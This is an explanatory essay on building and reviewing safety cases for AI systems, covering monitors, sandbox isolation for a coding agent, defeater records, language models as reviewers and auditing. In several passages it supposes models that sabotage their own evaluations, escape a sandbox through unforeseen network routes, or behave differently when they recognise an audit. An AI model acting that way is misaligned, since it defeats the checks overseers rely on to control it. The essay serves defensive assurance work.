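A monitor needs a safety margin because it detects a false assumption only after the assumption has failed. Suppose an AI controller cools a computer room that must stay at or below 50 degrees. In the model, the temperature rises by at most 3 degrees between checks and by at most 4 more after the backup takes over, so the monitor must switch to the backup if the temperature is above 43. If a heatwave causes a rise of 6 degrees from 43 between checks, the monitor will detect this only at 49, and the room may reach 53. Switching above 40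 would keep the room within the limit despite this error.

A guarantee holds only while the model's assumptions do, so engineers who have one still have reason to monitor those assumptions. Hatfield-Dodds supports such monitoring but thinks it would be pointless if engineers really had a guarantee. His remark does show how misleading the word "guaranteed" can be when the conditions are left out.

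The last reply is that AI can help people build models and specifications, for example by finding cases that a draft specification handles badly. Dickson expects AI to help mainly with proofs, and the evidence so far partly supports him. ARIA cites a benchmark in which language models produced verified programs for 82% of specifications in Dafny, 44% in the Rust-based tool Verus and 27% in Lean. But the models did not have to write the specifications, and in the tests of translation into Lean, AI often got such statements wrong.

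Each reply deals with some of the objections better than others:

| Objection | Conservative models | Narrow domains | Runtime checks | Help from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete models | Work if the allowed range includes the truth, which the proof can't show | Leave fewer things to overlook | Reveal only mismatches that a sensor can detect | Can suggest omissions but can't show that none remain |
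| Poor initial data | The best answer, because ranges can replace exact values | Help where operators already measure the system | Correct the data as the system runs | Can't replace missing measurements |
| Complexity | Help if a simple limit is still useful | Avoid the problem and give up some uses | Shorten the period that the model has to cover | Can speed up modelling and proof, but people still have to audit the result |
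| Changing conditions | Cover only changes within the allowed range | Help if operators control the setting | The best answer if there is time for a safe backup to act | Can speed up revisions once someone notices the change |

For the data rule, the replies work well together, except that a monitor can't recall a message once the gateway has sent it. For advice, the conservative model permits nothing useful, the narrow domain removes most of the product, and the injury may happen weeks later, where no monitor can detect it. Dickson's conclusion is convincing for open-ended harms such as injury from advice, but too broad for physical systems that engineers understand and can return to a safe state.

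Ammann also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. He suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These can connect a proof to a particular system, but they add the hardware and its manufacturer to the trusted base.

### Asking for a checkable argument instead

Anthropic took a more modest position in 2024, when it published three sketches of safety cases for models that might be able to sabotage their own evaluations. It wrote that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's real-world safety is "probably infeasible", but it still wanted a safety case to be a clear, checkable argument, ideally for an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It judged that none of the three sketches fully succeeded.

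This approach differs less from Guaranteed Safe AI than it seems to. Ammann doesn't promise complete safety either, and both sides would accept a limit on the probability of harm. But Dalrymple and colleagues want to put what people know about the world into a formal model that a verifier can use, while Anthropic's sketches rely mostly on experiments. For example, one sketch proposes deliberately training models to behave badly and testing whether a monitor of their internal activity detects them. A reader can check whether the conclusion follows from the experiments, but has to judge whether these models resemble one that behaves badly without being deliberately trained to.

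### Whether a formal case would have exposed the isolation failures

A safety case for AI agents in a sandbox assumes some form of isolation, for instance that the agents can reach the internet only through an approved route. At OpenAI, isolation failed in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 and again in September through the configuration flaw.

A case written in Lean would have stated this assumption but not shown that it was false, just as Lean can't check whether a list of hazards is complete. Seeing the assumption written down might still have prompted somebody to test it.

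A more detailed formal model might have caught the September flaw, depending on where the flaw was. If the model included the network's settings, and a tool read the settings in use and worked out which connections they permit, an incorrect setting would make the proof fail. A proof limited to the scope of ARIA's cybersecurity call would not have covered the flaw, because that scope excludes misconfiguration.

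The July failure is harder to assess because Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* lists OpenAI's repairs but not the assumption that turned out to be false. OpenAI strengthened the isolation of untrusted code, tightened network restrictions, reduced standing privileges and removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

If agents are allowed to use a shared service that has its own outside connections, the proof that they are isolated needs a claim that the service gives them no way out. If nobody had examined the service, the case would show that this claim lacked support. But if reviewers had examined it and missed a flaw, the claim would be well supported and false, which is harder to notice than a stated omission such as seL4's timing channels.

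### Managing an environment assumption

A safety case needs a plan for each of its environment assumptions. For the coding agent's sandbox, an entry might look like this:

```
Assumption:       The sandbox has no route to the internet
                  except through the gateway.
Claims affected:  Goal 3, and therefore Goal 1
Who answers:      The head of infrastructure
Monitoring:       Every 5 minutes, a test program in the sandbox
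                  tries to connect directly to an outside server.
                  A meter on the outside link compares all traffic
                  with the gateway's records.
If it fails:      Cut the outside link within 1 minute, stop all
                  sessions and withdraw Goals 1 and 3.
```

The assumption has to be specific enough that someone could discover it is false. "The sandbox is secure" is too vague, because no single observation clearly contradicts it. The person responsible for the assumption also needs the authority to stop the system. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI sends alerts about likely violations of critical security boundaries to safety, security and research teams, which are all expected to act. Several teams can bring more expertise, but each may wait for another to act, so one named person should have final responsibility.

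The two monitors in the example detect different failures. The test program finds only the kind of route it tries. The meter can reveal a route that nobody thought of, because traffic that leaves the system without a matching gateway record must have taken another route. Monitoring also requires extra computing. OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring system adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

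The response should also cover cases where nobody is sure whether a violation has occurred. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. The teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a sensible default because nobody has to prove a violation before acting. But a fast agent can do a lot in an hour, and the hour starts only once a monitor has raised the concern.

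Engineers can calculate how much data could leave before a failure is detected and stopped. In the coding agent's case, a direct route could open just after a test and go undetected for 5 minutes, and cutting the link could take 1 more. If the link carries at most 10 megabytes a minute, no more than 60 megabytes can leave in those 6 minutes. The safety case can state this maximum as a separate claim for when isolation fails, provided that the test detects the route and that the rate limit is enforced outside the sandbox, where the same failure won't remove it.

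Anthropic's sketch based on a model's internal activity also includes a response to failure. The hypothetical developer ends any session in which the monitor detects signs of a harmful plan. If this happens more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

Some assumptions can't be managed like this. A safety case for exercise advice might assume that readers with heart disease will see a doctor before following it. The developer can't observe whether they do, and injury reports would arrive too late to protect the people injured. Nobody at the company could honestly vouch for this assumption, so the developer should either restrict the advice until the case no longer needs that assumption or claim only an injury rate that studies of real readers can support.

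## Reviewing what no proof checker can judge, and rechecking after changes

Suppose a proof checker has accepted both the gateway's proof and the derivation of Goal 1, and someone is responsible for each environment assumption. A reviewer of the coding agent's safety case still has to judge:

- whether the programmer and the engineers understand the interface claims in the same way
- whether the hazard list leaves out anything important, such as harmful code inside the project folder
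- whether the environment assumptions are true of the machine in use
- whether the sandbox's tests resemble what the agent will actually attempt

The GSN standard recommends Kelly's four-stage method for reviewing an argument. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages in order of difficulty. The reviewer first works out what the argument is, then looks for structural errors, such as circular reasoning or unsupported claims. Next, the reviewer checks that the documents explain every term well enough for an outsider. Finally, the reviewer asks whether the premises together are convincing enough to support the conclusion, and tries to defeat the argument.

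In the coding agent's case, software can find most structural errors, and a proof checker can confirm the formal steps. The rest of the review needs someone who understands the system, and reviewers usually know less about it than the people who built it. Kelly also warned that reviewers who struggle to find the argument tend to comment on the presentation instead.

### Raising and answering defeaters

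Defeaters, the specific reasons for doubt that a safety case should record, come in two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. For Goal 3, this might be a record of a program in the sandbox reaching an outside server directly. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, the sandbox's test report might cover last month's version. GSN has an extension for drawing both kinds as challenges to other parts of the diagram.

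The safety team can respond to a defeater by giving evidence that it is mistaken, changing the system, or narrowing the claim. If none of these removes the doubt, someone has to accept the remaining risk or withdraw the claim. The team should record why it dismissed a defeater, because the reason may stop being true.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for these records. They drew 16 criteria from 46 papers and arranged the form around six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how. A shortened card for the coding agent might look like this:

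```
Challenges:   The test report that supports Goal 3
What:         The tests used only the current model, so they may
              miss routes that another model would try.
Why:          The report assumes that future attempts will resemble
              past ones. If they don't, Goal 3 loses its support.
Who:          A security engineer, reviewing version 4 of the case
When:         Each time the model changes
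Where:        The sandbox
How:          Testers add attempts of their own design and repeat
              all the tests with each new model.
What remains: Routes that neither the models nor the testers try
Status:       Mitigated for the current model; reopen at the next
              model change
```

The questions make vague objections harder to write. Gohar and colleagues found that several published defeaters amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", which gives an engineer nothing to investigate.

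Their main example is a drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The safety argument assumed that extra sensors make detection more reliable, but according to the card, combining badly calibrated sensors amplifies their shared errors. Even filled in, the card leaves questions open. It reports delayed manoeuvres in two of eight test flights and a problem in 15% of 100 missions, but doesn't explain how the two figures relate. Its main remedy is to keep the camera from pointing near the sun, although it also lists radar clutter and partly hidden objects as causes.

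Gohar and colleagues applied the form to a second system, a molecular program for uses such as drug delivery, and published 12 more cards. They have not yet studied whether other people find the cards useful. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones to make the case look strong. The number of resolved defeaters is therefore a poor measure of a safety case's strength.

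### Language models as reviewers

Reviewing a long safety case takes experts a lot of time, so researchers have tried giving some of the work to language models. Yu and colleagues tested four models on four published assurance cases and used a fifth case as a worked example. The five cases cover three vehicle systems, a messaging server and a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief.

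They wrote instructions for each of the four review stages using what they call predicate-based rules. A model has to write `Issue` with the label and text of the faulty element, `Description` with an explanation, and `Suggest` with a remedy. These rules fix the answer's structure, but no solver or proof checker processes them, so an answer can follow the rules and still be false.

Each model reviewed each case at each stage five times, under three kinds of prompt, which produced 960 reviews. No answer key exists for these cases. One researcher therefore scored every review for informativeness, coherence (freedom from invented content) and usefulness, following guidelines agreed with a colleague. A score of 1 is best and 5 is worst. The averages over all three measures were:

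| Model | Plain prompt | With the rules | With the rules and a worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

The rules improved the scores of every model, but much of the gain was in informativeness, which is unsurprising because the rules require an explanation and a suggestion for every issue. At the last stage, where a reviewer looks for defeaters, the reviews written with the rules explained their objections well (informativeness averaged between 1.1 and 1.7), but the objections were only moderately helpful (usefulness averaged between 2.7 and 3.55).

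Two goals in the pump's case have the same label, G3. The goal that the pump avoids giving too much of the drug has no support, while the goal that it avoids giving too little does. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported the unsupported goal, but Gemini reported both as unsupported. GPT-4.1 once found all five duplicated labels in the case, but none of the models did so reliably, and a short script could do it every time. The models also criticised the cases for not explaining things that were covered in accompanying documents, which the models had not received.

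The models gave the cases similar average ratings but hardly agreed on individual ones. Their agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 on a standard measure where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to refine the reviews. Newer models would probably score better than these, which date from 2024 and early 2025. But without an answer key, even excellent scores wouldn't show how many flaws a model had missed.

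In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) tried to automate the next step, deciding which generated defeaters are good. They used 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for an earlier study. The defeaters concerned a car's adaptive cruise control and the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Two experts had scored each part of each defeater 0, 1 or 2, and they often disagreed. Their agreement on whether the cruise-control defeaters gave a good reason was slightly worse than chance.

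Rohlinger and colleagues trained small statistical classifiers mainly on defeaters that the experts had marked alike, then tested them mainly on the disputed ones. They report an average F1 score of 0.84, but they appear to have counted a classifier's mark as correct if it matched either expert's. F1 combines the rates of false alarms and misses, and a perfect score is 1.

That makes the test very easy when one expert has given a 1 and the other a 2. The published counts and agreement figures imply that a program that always gave a 2 for the reason would match at least one expert on 40 of the 42 disputed cruise-control defeaters. The classifier that Rohlinger and colleagues examined most closely gave a 2 in 40 of those 42 cases. Across both systems, its agreement with each expert separately ranged from −0.09 to 0.34 for the flaw and the reason. This is higher than the experts' agreement with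 each other, but the test set was mostly cases on which they disagreed. The experiment doesn't show that the classifier can tell a good defeater from a bad one.

Graydon and Lehman (2025), at NASA's Langley Research Center, asked in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* whether there was "any science behind the buzz". They had seen interest in such uses from DARPA and the US Federal Aviation Administration, whose AI roadmap suggests that AI could generate certification documents automatically. According to Yu and colleagues' summary, they concluded that nobody can yet say whether language models can do this work, and that more research is needed.

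Rohlinger and colleagues also found in their review that some studies use "defeater" to mean a hazard or failure of the system instead of a flaw in the argument. For example, "the disk may fail" is a possible failure, while "the disk tests used a different model of disk" is a reason to doubt the evidence. A model's long list of failures may look like a good review even if the model never examined the argument, and such a generic list can't replace a proper safety analysis either.

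The two experiments support Graydon and Lehman's caution, because neither measures how many known flaws a reviewer catches. Researchers could measure this by planting flaws in sound cases, for example by deleting a hazard or replacing a test report with one for an older version, and then counting the flaws and false alarms that models and people report. Until someone does this, a safety team can reasonably use a language model to suggest defeaters that a person then judges. The team shouldn't treat the absence of suggestions as evidence that the argument is sound, and it has to watch for human reviewers becoming less careful because a model has already checked the argument.

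### Updating the model

Review has to continue after release, because most AI systems change often. If a new component satisfies the same contract as the old one, the argument above it stands. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, give a fuller version of this condition for systems such as self-driving cars. Engineers need not verify the whole system again if they can show that the new component meets:

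- the same contracts, as far as other components can observe
- the same interface obligations, including what the exchanged data mean as well as their format
- the same transformation properties, which concern what must survive when software converts one representation into another

Their paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test the condition on a real update. The condition also requires evidence about the new component, and a matching data format provides very little of it.

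Suppose the company behind the coding agent replaces its AI model with a newer one that produces requests in exactly the same format. Some users also rely on a separate claim, that the agent's summary correctly reports whether the tests passed in at least 98% of sessions. The update affects the parts of the safety case differently:

| Part of the case | After the model update |
|---|---|
| Derivation of Goal 1 from the contracts | Stands, because it does not mention the model |
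| Gateway's proof | Stands, because it covers every possible request |
| Sandbox's test report | Needs review, because the tests may reflect what the old model attempted |
| Environment assumptions | Need another check, because installing the model may have changed settings on the machine |
| Claim about accurate summaries | Needs new tests, because the evidence is about the old model |

The sandbox's report is easy to overlook, because neither the sandbox nor its contract has changed. Suppose the report covers 3,000 sessions without a failure, which supports a failure rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. Suppose also that the sandbox blocks ordinary attempts to reach the network but, unknown to anyone, one unusual kind of attempt succeeds 10% of the time.

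If the old model makes this kind of attempt in one session in 10,000, the sandbox fails in 0.001% of sessions, and 3,000 tests will probably reveal no failures. If the new model makes it in 5% of sessions, the failure rate rises to 0.5%, five times the limit in the report. The old result was correct for the old model, but the tests measured the sandbox and the model together, and the safety case used the result as a measurement of the sandbox alone.

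The meaning of the data can change as well. Suppose a monitor asks for human approval whenever the model gives its confidence as 70% or lower. When the old model gives 70%, it is right about 70% of the time, but the new model gives 90% in the same cases. Both produce a number from 0 to 100, so the software runs without an error, but the monitor now lets through work that it used to hold for approval. Zheng and colleagues therefore want interfaces to specify how components represent uncertainty and under what conditions their outputs remain reliable.

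Conversions between formats can cause similar trouble. The parser that turns the model's text into requests might misread the new model's style of describing files. Goal 1 would still hold, but the agent may overwrite the wrong file inside the project folder, which would matter for a claim about the quality of its work.

### When the contract itself changes

Unless the new contract refines the old one, engineers have to follow the dependencies through the case. For example, if they let the coding agent rename files, a rename request will involve two paths, the old and the new, but the existing contracts refer to "the file" that a request names.

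1. The gateway's specification must require both paths to be inside the project folder. Otherwise the agent could move a file out of the folder by renaming it. The engineers then need a new proof.
2. The sandbox assumes that carrying out a request affects only the file it names. This has to become "the files that it names", and someone has to check that the operating system's renaming function affects nothing else.
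3. The derivation of Goal 1 has to use the new wording. It still considers the first file changed outside the folder, but that file may now be either of two paths.
4. The log has to record both paths, or investigators won't be able to trace every change.

The claim about sending data must also be rechecked, even though renaming a file sends nothing. That claim depends on the gateway's settings staying intact, which depends on the agent not changing files outside the folder. A reviewer who searched the document only for the word "file" would miss this dependency, but rerunning a formal derivation with the new contracts would test it automatically.

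### Machine-readable claims in the release process

Following these dependencies by hand becomes impractical if a company releases new versions every week. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes automating much of the work through the Composable Assurance Framework. Tools would attach a machine-readable assertion to each dataset, model or other component, and the software that builds new versions would read these assertions before a release.

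An assertion has six parts: the property's identifier, a description in ordinary language, the measure, the measured value, the evidence and the context. In one example, an image classifier's accuracy under a specified attack is 0.85. The context gives the network's type, the dataset and the software version. The evidence includes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that in practice changes whenever the file does. Checking the hash therefore reveals when a test result for one version is presented as a result for another.

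Rules then calculate assertions for combined or modified components:

| Rule | Zhao's example | How the result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation carries an assertion through a change | Merging 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate with 2,000 that are 80% accurate gives 92% | If half of all questions concern the new documents, the average accuracy of the documents consulted is only 87.5% |
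| Aggregation combines assertions about parallel components | When models with robustness of 0.8 and 0.6 vote, the result is the lower value, 0.6 | A vote can be less reliable than its least reliable member |
| Dependency makes one assertion rest on others | "Truthful" depends on accurate data and on a search that usually finds the right document | The chatbot may find the right document and misreport it |

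The rule of taking the lower value isn't always conservative, though Zhao calls it that. Suppose three models vote on ten attacked images. All three are right about four of the images. Only one model is right about each of the other six, and each model is right about two of those. Every model scores 60%, so the rule gives 60% for the group, but the majority is right about only 40% of the images.

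The formula for "truthful" also has a logical gap. In the formula, if the assertion is valid, then the data and the search have passed their checks. A safety argument needs the converse, that passing these checks is enough to make the chatbot truthful.

Another, more careful propagation rule applies when a model is trained on a dataset asserted to contain no personal data. The framework gives the model a measured score for how well it resists attempts to find out what was in its training data, rather than copying the true-or-false assertion from the dataset. An update to the coding agent's model also needs new measurements instead of inherited results.

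At release, a policy compares the assertions with fixed requirements and blocks any version that fails. In Zhao's example policy, the chatbot must count as truthful and score above 0.95 for resisting attempts to make it break its rules. Performance results count only if the training run finished properly, which in the example means the validation loss (error on held-out data) stayed below 0.05 for the last ten passes through the training data.

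The case study follows this chatbot through an update of its documents, training and use. After several weeks, automatic checks on 1,000 answers show that factual errors have risen from 2% to 5%. The policy alerts an engineer at 3% and restores the previous version above 4%. Restoring it automatically is sensible when a release is faulty, but the case study attributes these errors to users asking about new topics. The previous version would probably struggle with those topics too, and nobody has tested it on them.

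Zhao mentions a prototype but reports no measurements from it, such as how many faulty releases it blocked or how long the checks took. The claim that a full check would take seconds is an estimate. The framework is formal in that its data and rules have a precise notation, but Zhao doesn't define when a combined assertion is true or prove that the rules preserve truth, so none of the chatbot's safety is formally proved. An assertion can contain the result of a formal proof, but the rules applied to it afterwards still need justification.

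The framework's most practical part may be how it handles changes. It stores earlier results, marks a changed component, and rechecks only what depends on it. For the coding agent, this works if someone has recorded that the sandbox's test report depends on the model version. If the report lists only the sandbox as a dependency, the software will keep the old result after a model update without warning. Zhao also suggests adding signed expert reviews for properties that are hard to measure, and experts could usefully review each test's dependencies in the same way.

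Cârlan and colleagues' 2024 work on dynamic safety cases has a similar aim but leaves more to people. They adapt methods from self-driving cars to frontier AI, combining arguments that software can partly check with safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. When an indicator crosses its limit, the developer knows which claim to revise. Their example is a template for arguing about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Their system suits claims that need judgement, while Zhao's automatic gate suits requirements with a clear numerical threshold, but neither can make up for an initial argument that was wrong.

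### What an outside auditor can check

An outside auditor may have no access to the model's weights or the source code around it. The upper layer of a two-layer safety case contains neither, so the auditor can still read the interface claims, derive the top claim from them, question the hazard list and raise new defeaters. The auditor can also consult the record of earlier defeaters. Gohar and colleagues want this record to include the background of the people who raised each defeater, the version concerned and the history of the discussion. If every entry dates from the week before the audit, the auditor has good reason to ask more questions.

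Checking the proofs is harder. The auditor could run comparator at the developer's site and read the theorem about the gateway. But that theorem is about a formal description of the gateway, which may reveal almost as much as the source code. If the developer keeps the description secret, the auditor learns that the theorem holds for the description but can't tell whether the description matches how the gateway behaves.

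Hashes let an auditor check whether the developer tested the version it released, without revealing any files. The auditor compares the hash in the test report with the hash of the version in use to see if they match. The auditor has to trust the machine that computes the hash, perhaps through remote attestation, and a match doesn't show whether the tests were any good.

The auditor can also test the running system from outside, for example by asking the agent to write to a file outside the project folder. If 300 independent, realistic attempts all fail, that is evidence that such attempts succeed at most about 1% of the time, but only if the model doesn't recognise the audit and behave differently. The auditor needs access to internal records, or help from someone who has it, to find out whether the running gateway matches its formal description or whether the developer left unfavourable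 tests out of the report.

Disclosure rules can give outsiders a starting point. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to report how far third-party evaluators took part in their catastrophic risk assessments. It doesn't require them to commission an audit, so a developer can comply by reporting that no outsiders took part.
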